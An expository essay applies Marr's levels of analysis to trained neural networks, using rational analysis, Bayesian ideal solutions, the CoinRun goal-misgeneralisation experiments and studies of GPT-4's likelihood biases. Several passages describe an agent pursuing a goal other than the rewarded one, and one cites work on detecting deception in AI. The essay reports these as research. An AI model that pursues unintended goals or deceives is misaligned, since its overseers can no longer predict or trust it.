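# Computational-level and algorithmic-level explanations of trained neural networks

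## What a system does, and how it does it

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour by training on examples. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so anyone who wants to know what a trained network is doing has to work it out afterwards. This means working out two different things: what problem the network solves and what procedure it runs.

A computational-level explanation explains what problem a system solves, why it solves that problem, and what the ideal solution is. An algorithmic-level explanation describes the representations a system uses and the steps it takes to get from input to output. For example, "this calculator adds" is part of a computational-level explanation, while "it adds the ones column first and carries" is part of an algorithmic-level one. Both can be true at once, but evidence for the first may not be evidence for the second.

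### Marr's three levels

The terms come from research on vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. He complained that artificial intelligence researchers of his day would write a program that managed some task and treat the program as a theory of the task. His main illustration of what they were missing is a supermarket cash register.

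| Level | Marr's questions | The cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the goal, why is it the appropriate one, and what is the logic of the strategy for reaching it? | Addition, because of how shoppers expect prices to combine |
| Algorithmic | What represents the input and the output, and what algorithm turns one into the other? | Decimal digits, which the machine adds column by column, carrying where needed |
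| Implementation | What physical parts realise the representation and the algorithm? | Gears, or wires and transistors |

A computational-level explanation establishes what the cash register does and why. The register does addition, which maps a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of four rules that, according to Marr, people expect a bill to obey. Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged. The order in which the goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total. Neither does splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying something and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

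Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition, which is slightly too strong. A register that combined prices *x* and *y* into the cube root of *x*³ + *y*³ would obey all four rules, but it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. Adding the rule that *n* one-cent items cost *n* cents is enough to define addition for prices in whole cents. Marr's larger point still holds, but the example shows how much a computational-level explanation depends on its constraints. If one is missing, more than one function can satisfy the rest.

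None of this depends on how anyone writes the numbers, which is a choice made at the algorithmic level. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. For example, powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, and powers of two in binary. The algorithm depends on the notation, since carrying column by column is of little use with Roman numerals.

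The implementation level describes how the algorithm is physically realised. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register's transistors. Marr also gives the example of a machine built entirely from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe using a standard unbeatable algorithm.

Both words in "computational level" can mislead. "Computational" suggests the process of computing, which is what the other levels describe. Anderson (1990), in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, complained that the name had kept him from seeing Marr's point. "Level" suggests wholes and parts, as when a brain is at a higher level than its cells, but Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist that Marr meant three analyses of the same device.

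### One function, many procedures

There are several ways to compute 27 + 15. A student using the school method adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, and finishes with 42. Someone doing it mentally might work from the left, adding 20 and 10 to get 30, then 7 and 5 to get 12, for a total of 42. A small child might start at 27 and count up fifteen times. A machine with enough storage might look the answer up in a table without doing any arithmetic. All four methods give the same answer for any numbers small enough to fit in the table.

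*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, maps each implementation to one algorithm and each algorithm to one input-output function. Many implementations share an algorithm, and many algorithms share a function. Knowing the algorithm is therefore enough to identify the function, but knowing the function only narrows the algorithm down to a class. Even a perfect match between a system's answers and the ideal answers doesn't show which procedure produced them.

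Response times and errors can help show which algorithm a system uses. Adding by counting up takes longer as the second number grows, whereas adding column by column takes longer as the number of digits grows. A person who adds by column but forgets to carry will get 32 for 27 + 15, which is ten too low. Marr relied on this kind of evidence in his work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from two eyes' images. He and Tomaso Poggio published two matching algorithms based on the same computational theory, one in 1976 and the other in 1979. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something like the 1979 algorithm rather than the 1976 one.

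Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The task and the hardware both narrow the choice of algorithm. For example, a brain has thousands of times more connections than cells, so it suits parallel methods better than a conventional computer does. But many options remain at each level. A few years earlier, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr had counted four levels and made the stronger claim that they were "nearly independent". Even the weaker claim may not hold for trained networks.

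He concluded that a question may be answerable at one level but not at another. Physical mechanism mostly explains the afterimage of a light bulb, but it doesn't fully explain why the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, seems to flip between two orientations. Some circuit in the brain presumably has two stable states, but a full explanation must also include the fact that the drawing has two equally plausible readings as a solid object.

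Marr thought the computational level was the most important of the three levels. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, whose shape makes no sense without aerodynamics. His advice is to start with the problem a system solves, but researchers also need a way to derive predictions from that problem.

### Predicting behaviour from the problem

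John R. Anderson, a cognitive psychologist who had spent years building detailed models of mental mechanisms, proposed a method called rational analysis in his 1990 book. It derives a system's expected behaviour from the problem the system faces and its environment, assuming as little as possible about what is inside the system. Anderson noticed that Marr's approach makes three assumptions: that the system is a solution to the problem, that the problem has more or less one best solution, and that something forced the system to adopt it.

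The method has six steps. The theorist specifies the system's goals, builds a formal model of its environment, and makes minimal assumptions about the limits on its computation. The theorist then derives the optimal behaviour from these, checks it against existing experimental results and, if the predictions are wrong, starts again.

Human memory was his best-developed case. Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, a conference paper he wrote while the book was in press, treats remembering as a search through a library. Each stored memory has some probability *P* of being the one a person needs now. Fetching a useless memory has a cost, *C*ₚ, and so does missing a needed one, *C*ᵣ, which is normally much larger. The best policy is to consider memories in descending order of *P* and stop when

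*P* · *C*ᵣ < (1 − *P*) · *C*ₚ

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a useless fetch, the search should continue until the best remaining candidate has less than a 1 in 21 chance of being needed.

The paper then applies rational analysis to Anderson's own earlier theory. People who have learned many facts about a lawyer are slower to recognise any one of them. His older model explained this by "spreading activation", a fixed quantity of activity that flows out from the concept *lawyer* and is divided among more paths as facts are added. Rational analysis explains the slowing without any such flow. With *n* facts about the lawyer, each has roughly a 1/*n* chance of being the relevant one, and a memory suited to its environment should give less priority to less likely facts. Anderson had run an experiment that separated the number of facts from their probability, and he reports that probability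 mattered, not the number of facts. He allows that the mind may still use spreading activation, but the slowing is poor evidence for it, because any mechanism that approximated the best policy would produce the same effect.

Critics have called such analyses "just-so stories", in which the theorist invents an environment to fit the data. The criticism has some merit, since most of these models lack hard evidence about the environments people live in, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Memory is a partial exception, because Anderson and Lael Schooler found that words recur in *New York Times* headlines in roughly the pattern assumed in the memory model. Researchers later had to change the model after studying much larger collections of text from Twitter and Reddit, which suggests that it is falsifiable.

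Rational analysis also changes what a computational-level explanation describes. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that Marr wanted a slightly idealised account of the function a system actually computes, whereas researchers who build Bayesian models of the mind ask what function it *should* compute and assume that the system comes close. Work on neural networks now usually follows the second usage, in which the ideal solution is the best input-output function for a stated problem, whether or not any system can compute it.

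### Bayes' rule

When the problem involves uncertainty, the ideal solution usually comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d*:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) · P(*h*) / P(*d*)

P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(*d* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(*d*) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

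Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, and it lands heads three times. A fair coin does that with probability 1/8 and a two-headed coin with probability 1. The posterior probability that the coin has two heads is therefore (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2), or 8/9. A forecast of the next toss should weight each hypothesis by its posterior, which gives heads a probability of 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, or 17/18. A single tail would reduce the probability that the coin has two heads to zero.

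The rule determines the right answer but not how to compute it. Someone could apply the formula directly, or keep a running tally of heads and tails and look up the forecast in a table.

### What a trained network is

A network consists of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Each unit has an activation, a number computed by multiplying each incoming activation by its link's weight, adding the results, and applying a simple fixed function to the total. If a unit receives activations of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −3, the total is 0.5. In most networks the units form layers, and one pass from input to output means feeding numbers into the first layer and computing each layer in turn. In a network for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers might come to detect edges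 and later ones combine these into faces or objects.

The weights stay the same from one input to the next, once training is over. The activations are different for every input.

Training sets a network's weights, which typically start out random. The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is, and backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) notes that this basic idea has not changed since neural networks began. Networks have grown, however, and can now have up to trillions of weights.

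Developers first train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, on next-token prediction. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did follow. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Developers usually then train the network further with other losses.

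### Why the distinction matters for networks

On the face of it, a network should be the easiest thing in the world to explain. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, who apply Marr's scheme to language models, observe that people write the training objective themselves, so it is one of the few things about such a system that they understand well. Anderson's assumption that something pushed the system towards a good solution is also easier to defend for a network than for a brain, since training does the pushing in plain view. And a developer can print out every weight. (Outsiders often cannot, because many companies keep the weights of their leading models private.)

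Knowing the objective is still not enough to know which function the network learned, because training lowers the loss on particular examples and many functions fit the same examples. Griffiths and colleagues give a small example in which a learner sees that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string and has to guess another. "3,4 -> 5" is a sensible guess if the learner treats the digits as points on a number line, and "3,4 -> 3" is sensible if it favors strings built from characters it has already seen. Anyone with the weights can run a network on a new input to see what it does, but they cannot run it on every input.

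Having a network's weights is not enough to know what procedure it follows. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Because engineers had designed the chip, the results could be compared with how it actually worked. Some components looked selective in the same way as single neurons in sensory cortex, but the analysis did not recover how the processor worked. The study counts against the methods it used, and better ones may exist, but it shows that researchers can have complete data about a system's parts and still not know its algorithm.

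*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network whose layout is well suited to an algorithm may not run that algorithm once trained, because the computation also depends on the learned weights.

So the explanation has to come from investigation. The investigator first states which problem the network solves, then derives the ideal answer and compares the network's behaviour with it. If the model's outputs or its training involve randomness, the investigator also has to decide whether the random draws count as an approximation to the ideal posterior. Only after this can the investigator know to look inside the network for the quantities that the ideal solution needs. Finding them suggests a procedure the network might use, which the investigator can test by altering activations and observing the effect on the output. In some networks these steps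 can't be separated, and the problem, the ideal solution and the procedure have to be worked out together.

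## Stating which problem the network solves

Researchers have applied Marr's levels both to the process that trains a network and to the trained network itself. A correct account of one can look badly wrong as an account of the other, so anyone stating the problem has to choose between them at the start.

### The training process and the trained network

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to the training process. One of their examples is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the system receives a numerical reward for doing well. They place the goal of maximising reward at the computational level and Q-learning, the rule by which the system learns, at the algorithmic level. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow from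 each action in each situation. After every move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for any action in the new situation. A rule called SARSA has the same goal but uses the estimate for the action the system actually takes next, so it is a different algorithm. The network's architecture and the rest of the software belong to the implementation level.

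None of this describes what a trained DQN does when it plays. The network, which is no longer learning, takes in the screen and returns one estimate for each possible action, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. This description leaves out how the network gets from pixels to estimates, and Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, criticise Hamrick and Mohamed's scheme for the same omission. They want to apply the levels to the trained network itself, but argue that this is trivial unless someone has interpreted the network's activations. Without an interpretation, an investigator can say only that the representations are lists of numbers and the algorithm is one pass from input to output, which is true of every network.

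Their argument mostly concerns the algorithmic level. Experiments with GPT-4 have shown that an investigator can still say something substantial about the problem a trained network solves without looking at its activations.

The two papers also have different aims. Hamrick and Mohamed wanted people who design learning systems to argue more productively. They discuss the complaint that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is, which could be an objection to the goal, because maximising points doesn't require knowledge of objects, or to the type of network, whose representations may suit objects badly. Both readings are useful to someone building the next system, but finding out whether a particular trained DQN represents the ball requires examining that network.

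Hamrick and Mohamed mention a proposal by Poggio, Marr's collaborator on stereo vision, to add learning to the scheme as a further level. It seems simpler to treat training and the trained network as two systems, each with three levels. The problem for training is to find weights with a low loss, and its algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to those weights. The trained network's problem is whatever its weights turn out to be good for. Training is strong evidence about that problem, but the problem the network solves can differ from the one it was trained to solve.

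### Four things people call the goal

Even for a trained network, people use "goal" for four different things. The platform game CoinRun illustrates the differences. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

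| What "goal" can mean | The CoinRun network | A language model after next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective | Reward for reaching the coin | A low loss on the token that comes next |
| The ideal solution on the training distribution | Any way of playing that reliably reaches a coin at the far right | The true probability of every possible next token, given the text so far |
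| The function the network learned | The move it makes for every possible screen | The probabilities it gives for every possible text |
| A goal it pursues in new situations | Getting to the right-hand end | Disputed, and possibly none |

The developers choose the training objective. Together with the training distribution (the kinds of example the network trains on and how often each occurs), the objective mathematically determines the ideal solution, though there can be more than one. The ideal also depends on whether "the distribution" means the particular tasks in the training set, which makes a memorising predictor ideal, or the wider population they came from, which makes a generalising one ideal. The network's weights determine the function it has learned, whether or not that function is close to any ideal.

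A goal in new situations is a short description of the learned function that lets someone predict what the system will do where it hasn't been tested. Some systems don't have one, such as a network that has memorised a fixed sequence of button presses. That network would have a learned function, but no goal would help predict what it would do on a new level.

### What the reward left open

Langosco and colleagues tested the trained network on levels with the coin in random places. It usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, but "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the objective did not favour either.

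When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the network became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper, describes a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. The reward was the same each time, so a useful problem statement has to include the data as well as the objective. "Reach the coin" predicts the wrong behaviour on the new levels, while "reach the coin on levels where it is always at the far right" at least indicates that the network may have learned either to reach the coin or to go right.

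"Go right" was still a hypothesis. The training levels all ended in a wall, so the network might have learned to go to walls instead. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and all 114 times the network reached it, the network kept going through it. But the network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward and guided the learning of moves. Its estimates were highest when the player was just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The same training with the same reward had produced one output that favoured going right and another that favoured the wall.

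Even "go right" is not quite accurate. A player who couldn't see the coin would still bump into it sometimes. The researchers worked out how often such a player would miss the coin, and the trained network missed it less often, so the coin apparently still somewhat influenced its moves.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The CoinRun researchers guessed a goal and then designed a test for it. They also proposed a way of inferring goals with Bayes' rule. For a goal *R* and an observed path *τ*,

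P(*R* | *τ*) ∝ P(*τ* | *R*) · P(*R*)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Before using this, an investigator should check that the system has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues do so by comparing two explanations of the path. One averages over possible goals, and the other averages over fixed rules that map each situation to a move. In a small grid world, they considered a player that went reliably to the place where its target used to be. The goal-based explanation had a probability above 99.9%. For a player that got stuck when it started from a new square, the figure was about 7%. The method therefore separates a system with the wrong goal from one that has merely failed, at least in a world small enough to list every possible goal. In larger worlds the sums become intractable, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

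More data of the same kind would not help either. If everything a system has done is equally probable under two goals, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged from the prior. More levels with the coin at the far right would not distinguish "go right" from "go to the coin", but even one level with the coin somewhere else might.

More recently, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived theoretical bounds on what an agent might do in an environment where nobody has observed it. Their paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assumes that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. If that assumption holds, nobody can use the agent's observed behaviour alone to predict it more precisely than these bounds allow.

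Language models are harder still. With an animal, an observer can usually take the goal for granted and infer the belief. If a hungry dog goes to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that for a language model both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. An observer can't tell from a false statement alone whether it came from a mistaken belief or from a goal other than accuracy.

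*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses evidence from training instead. A language model reads responses from successive stages of another model's training and names objectives that would explain the trends, in terms an ordinary person could understand. This could reveal what the training rewards in practice, which is useful when the reward is complicated. These trends are weaker evidence about what the finished model will do in new situations. The CoinRun network, for example, got better at both going right and reaching coins during training, so watching it improve would not have shown which behavior would last.

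### What a good problem statement predicts

A problem statement is useful if it predicts something that people wouldn't otherwise expect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the best-known example for language models in *Embers of Autoregression*, where autoregression means next-token prediction. Following Anderson, they describe a problem by its goal, its environment and the limits on computation. For a network, these are the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. A language model's problem is then to predict the next word of internet text using the mechanisms available in a neural network. People use the trained model to do arithmetic or decode messages, but training shaped it to predict text.

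From this they predicted that a model would do worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. The argument uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input means finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) · P(output)

The second factor is how common the output is in general. In a task with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so it alone should determine the output. But a trained network is unlikely to have learned the first factor perfectly.

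Suppose the correct reading of a coded message is an odd sentence, and a wrong reading is a sentence 200 times as common. A perfect decoder would give them likelihoods of 1 and 0, so the correct reading would score higher however common the wrong one was. A slightly imperfect decoder might give them 0.9 and 0.01. Multiplying each likelihood by how common the sentence is gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the correct reading and 0.01 × 200 = 2 for the wrong one, so the wrong one scores higher.

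McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Many of its errors look like the one in the worked example. For instance, it decoded "Annathon" as "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users". When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. Ku and colleagues report that in a counting task it was right 97% of the time when a list contained 30 letters and 17% when it contained 29. This is presumably because people write "30" more often than "29".

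The 97% may overstate how well GPT-4 counts. If a model tends to answer 30 whenever it is unsure, it will score well on lists of 30 without counting them. In one example from *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 29.

The problem statement also led to the prediction that models would do worse on rarer tasks. Rot-13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as rot-2, which moves each letter two places. Rot-2 is no harder for anyone who knows how shifting works, but both models did much worse on it. The researchers also expected the likelihood of the input to matter, though less than that of the output, and the results roughly matched. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences into rot-13 and 11% of unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

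The unlikely sentences might have been harder in some other way. McCoy and colleagues made their medium-likelihood sentences by replacing words in ordinary ones with less expected words that had the same number of letters and tokens. They made the least likely set by shuffling the middle words of those sentences. They also tested both models on spelling 1,000 words, and both got more than 99% right. These controls make length and spelling poor explanations of the results.

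The findings don't show what procedure the network uses. McCoy and colleagues say they work at Marr's computational level and do not claim that the network computes a prior and a likelihood. A network that had simply been trained more on common strings would show much the same pattern.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, returned to ciphers with three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.2. They gave each model random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters are no evidence for any shift, so a model with no preference would give all 26 the same probability, but none of the three did. One of the Gemma models strongly favoured a single shift, which the researchers suggest may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three.

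They infer the preferences as a Bayesian prior, but stress that they don't assume the models are Bayesian internally. The Bayesian method adds very little in this experiment because the prompts contain no evidence, so the formula for the best estimate just averages the model's answers on a logarithmic scale and pulls the average slightly towards an even spread. This reliably measures what the models favour without evidence, and the result fits the *Embers* account, but it doesn't show that the same preference affects their answers when they have real evidence.

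### Further training changes the problem

Developers rarely train a language model on next-token prediction alone. *Embers of Autoregression* leaves later training out of its analysis, on the grounds that next-token training lasts much longer and probably shapes a model more. That simplification was reasonable in 2023, but it became harder to defend once companies began to train models specifically to reason.

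McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. It did much better than the older models on rare tasks, but likelihood still affected its accuracy. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

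The effect of rare tasks was harder to see, partly because o1 got nearly everything right. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. The researchers then made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with *i*, and o1 did substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

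Companies have since released much stronger models, so these scores are out of date. McCoy and colleagues draw a more lasting lesson from them, that a problem statement has to include every kind of optimisation that developers applied to the system.

For one common kind of further training, the new ideal solution has an exact formula. The developers reward the model for good answers and penalise it for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this stage. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the base model's probability of giving answer *y* to some prompt, *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer, and *b* a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The problem is to choose new probabilities *p*(*y*) that maximise

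*J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *b* Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one, which is zero when they are the same. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the maximum with calculus, but rearranging the terms also works. Since *r*(*y*) equals *b* log exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

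*J* = −*b* Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*) / (*p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*))]

Let *Z* be the sum of *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) over all answers, and define

*p*\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) / *Z*

Substituting this gives

*J* = *b* log *Z* − *b* Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*) / *p*\*(*y*)]

The first term doesn't depend on *p*. The remaining sum is another divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p*\*. The ideal solution is therefore *p*\*.

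Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and only the second earns a reward of 1. With *b* = 1, the weights are 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 × *e*, or about 1.09, for the second, which raises the second answer's probability to 0.64. Halving the penalty to *b* = 0.5 raises it to 0.83. At *b* = 1, the ideal model still gives the unrewarded answer often because the penalty for always giving the second answer would outweigh the extra reward. A model that always gave the second answer would score 0.08 on *J*, compared with 0.40 for the unchanged base model and 0.52 for the ideal model.

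The formula for *p*\* has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base model takes the place of the prior, exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) takes the place of the likelihood, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. *p*\* can even be read as an actual posterior. If a judge always accepted the second answer and accepted the first with probability 1/*e*, or about 0.37, the probability that an accepted answer was the second one would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.37), which is 0.64 again. But no such judge exists, and the developers decide how strong the "evidence" is when they choose *b*. *p*\* is also a distribution over answers, whereas the posterior that some researchers use to describe training itself is over networks.

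If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. At *b* = 0.5, if every other answer earns nothing, a correct answer with a base probability of 0.4 rises to 0.83, but one with a base probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.07. Both improve but a gap remains, which resembles what happened with o1. The resemblance is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training. McCoy and colleagues offer two other explanations. Likelihood may affect the text of the reasoning as the model generates it, or it may affect which line of reasoning the model chooses.

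Actual training may not reach *p*\* either. Fan notes that the usual algorithms optimise substitutes for *J*, and that the result describes the target they approximate.

### Behaviour that serves no purpose

Some researchers doubt that explanations should start from the problem. In *Letting Structure Emerge* (2010), James McClelland and colleagues argued against the Bayesian approach to human thought. They held that thought and language emerge from large numbers of simple processes, and that the abstractions in Bayesian models are sometimes useful but often misleading, because they don't correspond to anything in those processes. If so, some behaviour is a by-product of the mechanism and has no functional explanation, and asking what problem it solves will only produce an invented answer.

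Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward hadn't favoured colour over shape, since the target in training was always both yellow and a line. The preference must come from the architecture, the learning algorithm or some accident of training, and it would be a mistake to look for a purpose behind it.

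In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues don't expect goals to explain every property of a language model. But they include the architecture in their problem statement, which lets it cover some by-products. They compare these by-products to the blind spot in human vision, which doesn't help people see but exists because of where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

Ku and colleagues add that an ideal solution is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the departures show what needs explaining at another level. For example, the probabilities that GPT-4 gives for an event and for its opposite should add up to 1, but they systematically don't. Probability theory is needed to recognize this as an error, but it doesn't explain why the error occurs.

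This reply is fair, but it could let an investigator credit every success to the problem statement and blame every failure on the mechanism, so that no result would ever count against the statement. Investigators can guard against this by writing the statement down first and looking for cases where a rival statement would predict something else. For example, "GPT-4 predicts internet text" gives a reason why 29 letters should be harder to count than 30, while "GPT-4 counts letters" gives none. For the network in the maze, a computational-level explanation based on the reward and the training levels predicts that it will go to yellow lines, but not how it will respond to red lines and yellow gems.

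## Deriving the ideal answer and comparing the network with it

After stating the problem, an investigator has to work out the best possible answer and measure how close the network comes to it. This can't be done exactly for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probability of every next word, so researchers train networks on artificial data instead. They draw a task at random, generate a sequence from it, and train the network to predict each item from the ones before. The network can infer the task only from the sequence itself. An improvement in its predictions as the sequence goes on, with no change to its weights, is called in-context learning.

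The ideal solution to this problem is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions from all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the sequence so far.

### Why the average over tasks is best

The proof starts with the data and brings in the network later. Let *c* be the tokens so far (the context), *θ* a task and *b* a possible next token. Consider all the training sequences that begin with *c*. A fraction P(*θ* | *c*) of them came from task *θ*, and a fraction P(*b* | *c*, *θ*) of those continue with *b*. Adding over all tasks, the fraction that continue with *b* is

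*p*(*b* | *c*) = Σ P(*b* | *c*, *θ*) · P(*θ* | *c*)

This is the posterior predictive distribution. So far it is only a fact about how often each token follows *c*.

Now let *q*(*b* | *c*) be the probability the network gives to *b*. Its loss when *b* comes next is −log *q*(*b* | *c*), so its average loss in context *c* is

*L*(*c*) = −Σ *p*(*b* | *c*) log *q*(*b* | *c*)

Adding and subtracting Σ *p* log *p* splits this in two:

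*L*(*c*) = −Σ *p*(*b* | *c*) log *p*(*b* | *c*) + Σ *p*(*b* | *c*) log[*p*(*b* | *c*) / *q*(*b* | *c*)]

The network cannot change the sum on the left, which arises because the next token is partly random. The sum on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when *q* equals *p*. The training loss averages *L*(*c*) over contexts, so a network minimises it by outputting the posterior predictive distribution in every context that can occur.

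*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to a theorem Aitchison proved in 1975. The ideal answer can change with the loss. For example, if the network outputs a single number and is trained to minimise squared error, the best output is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real network will produce the ideal forecasts. Binz and colleagues point out that the network has to be capable of producing them and that training has to find weights that do so. They aren't very worried about capability, since a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find those weights. The loss also doesn't constrain what the network does in contexts that never occur in training.

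### Two ideal forecasts from the same draws

An urn contains balls marked 0 or 1. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its number and puts it back. If five of the first 32 draws are ones, what is the probability that the next ball is a one?

If every proportion of ones from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the posterior predictive probability that the next draw is a one, after *k* ones in *n* draws, is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here that gives 6/34, or 0.176.

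But suppose the draws came from one of two equally likely urns, one with 10% ones and the other with 50%. The 10% urn produces this sequence with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9²⁷, or about 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The 50% urn produces it with probability 0.5³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 2,500 times smaller. The draws almost certainly came from the 10% urn, so the forecast is about 0.100.

Each forecast is ideal for a different problem. A researcher might create the second problem by accident if she chose two proportions at random, got 0.1 and 0.5, and trained a network on those two urns. The forecast of 0.100 would then come from the memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, and the forecast of 0.176 from the generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution she drew the proportions from.

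The memorising predictor does better on the training urns but can do much worse on a new one. If a new urn gives 10 ones in 32 draws, the generalising predictor forecasts 0.32. The memorising predictor allows only 10% or 50% as the urn's share of ones. Because 50% is far more likely given these draws, it forecasts 0.48.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran a similar experiment with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one transformer on flips of coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on flips of coins with any probability of heads from 0% to 100%. They tested both on the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins and measured loss in bits. A prediction that gives the correct outcome a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the transformer trained on two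 biases was 2.293 bits lower than that of the transformer trained on all biases. The difference between the two ideal predictors is 2.290 bits.

### Doing the inference in advance

Applying Bayes' rule to a new sequence normally means comparing every hypothesis with the data. A trained network instead predicts from the sequence in one pass. This is called amortised inference because most of the computation happens during training, and many later predictions reuse the result.

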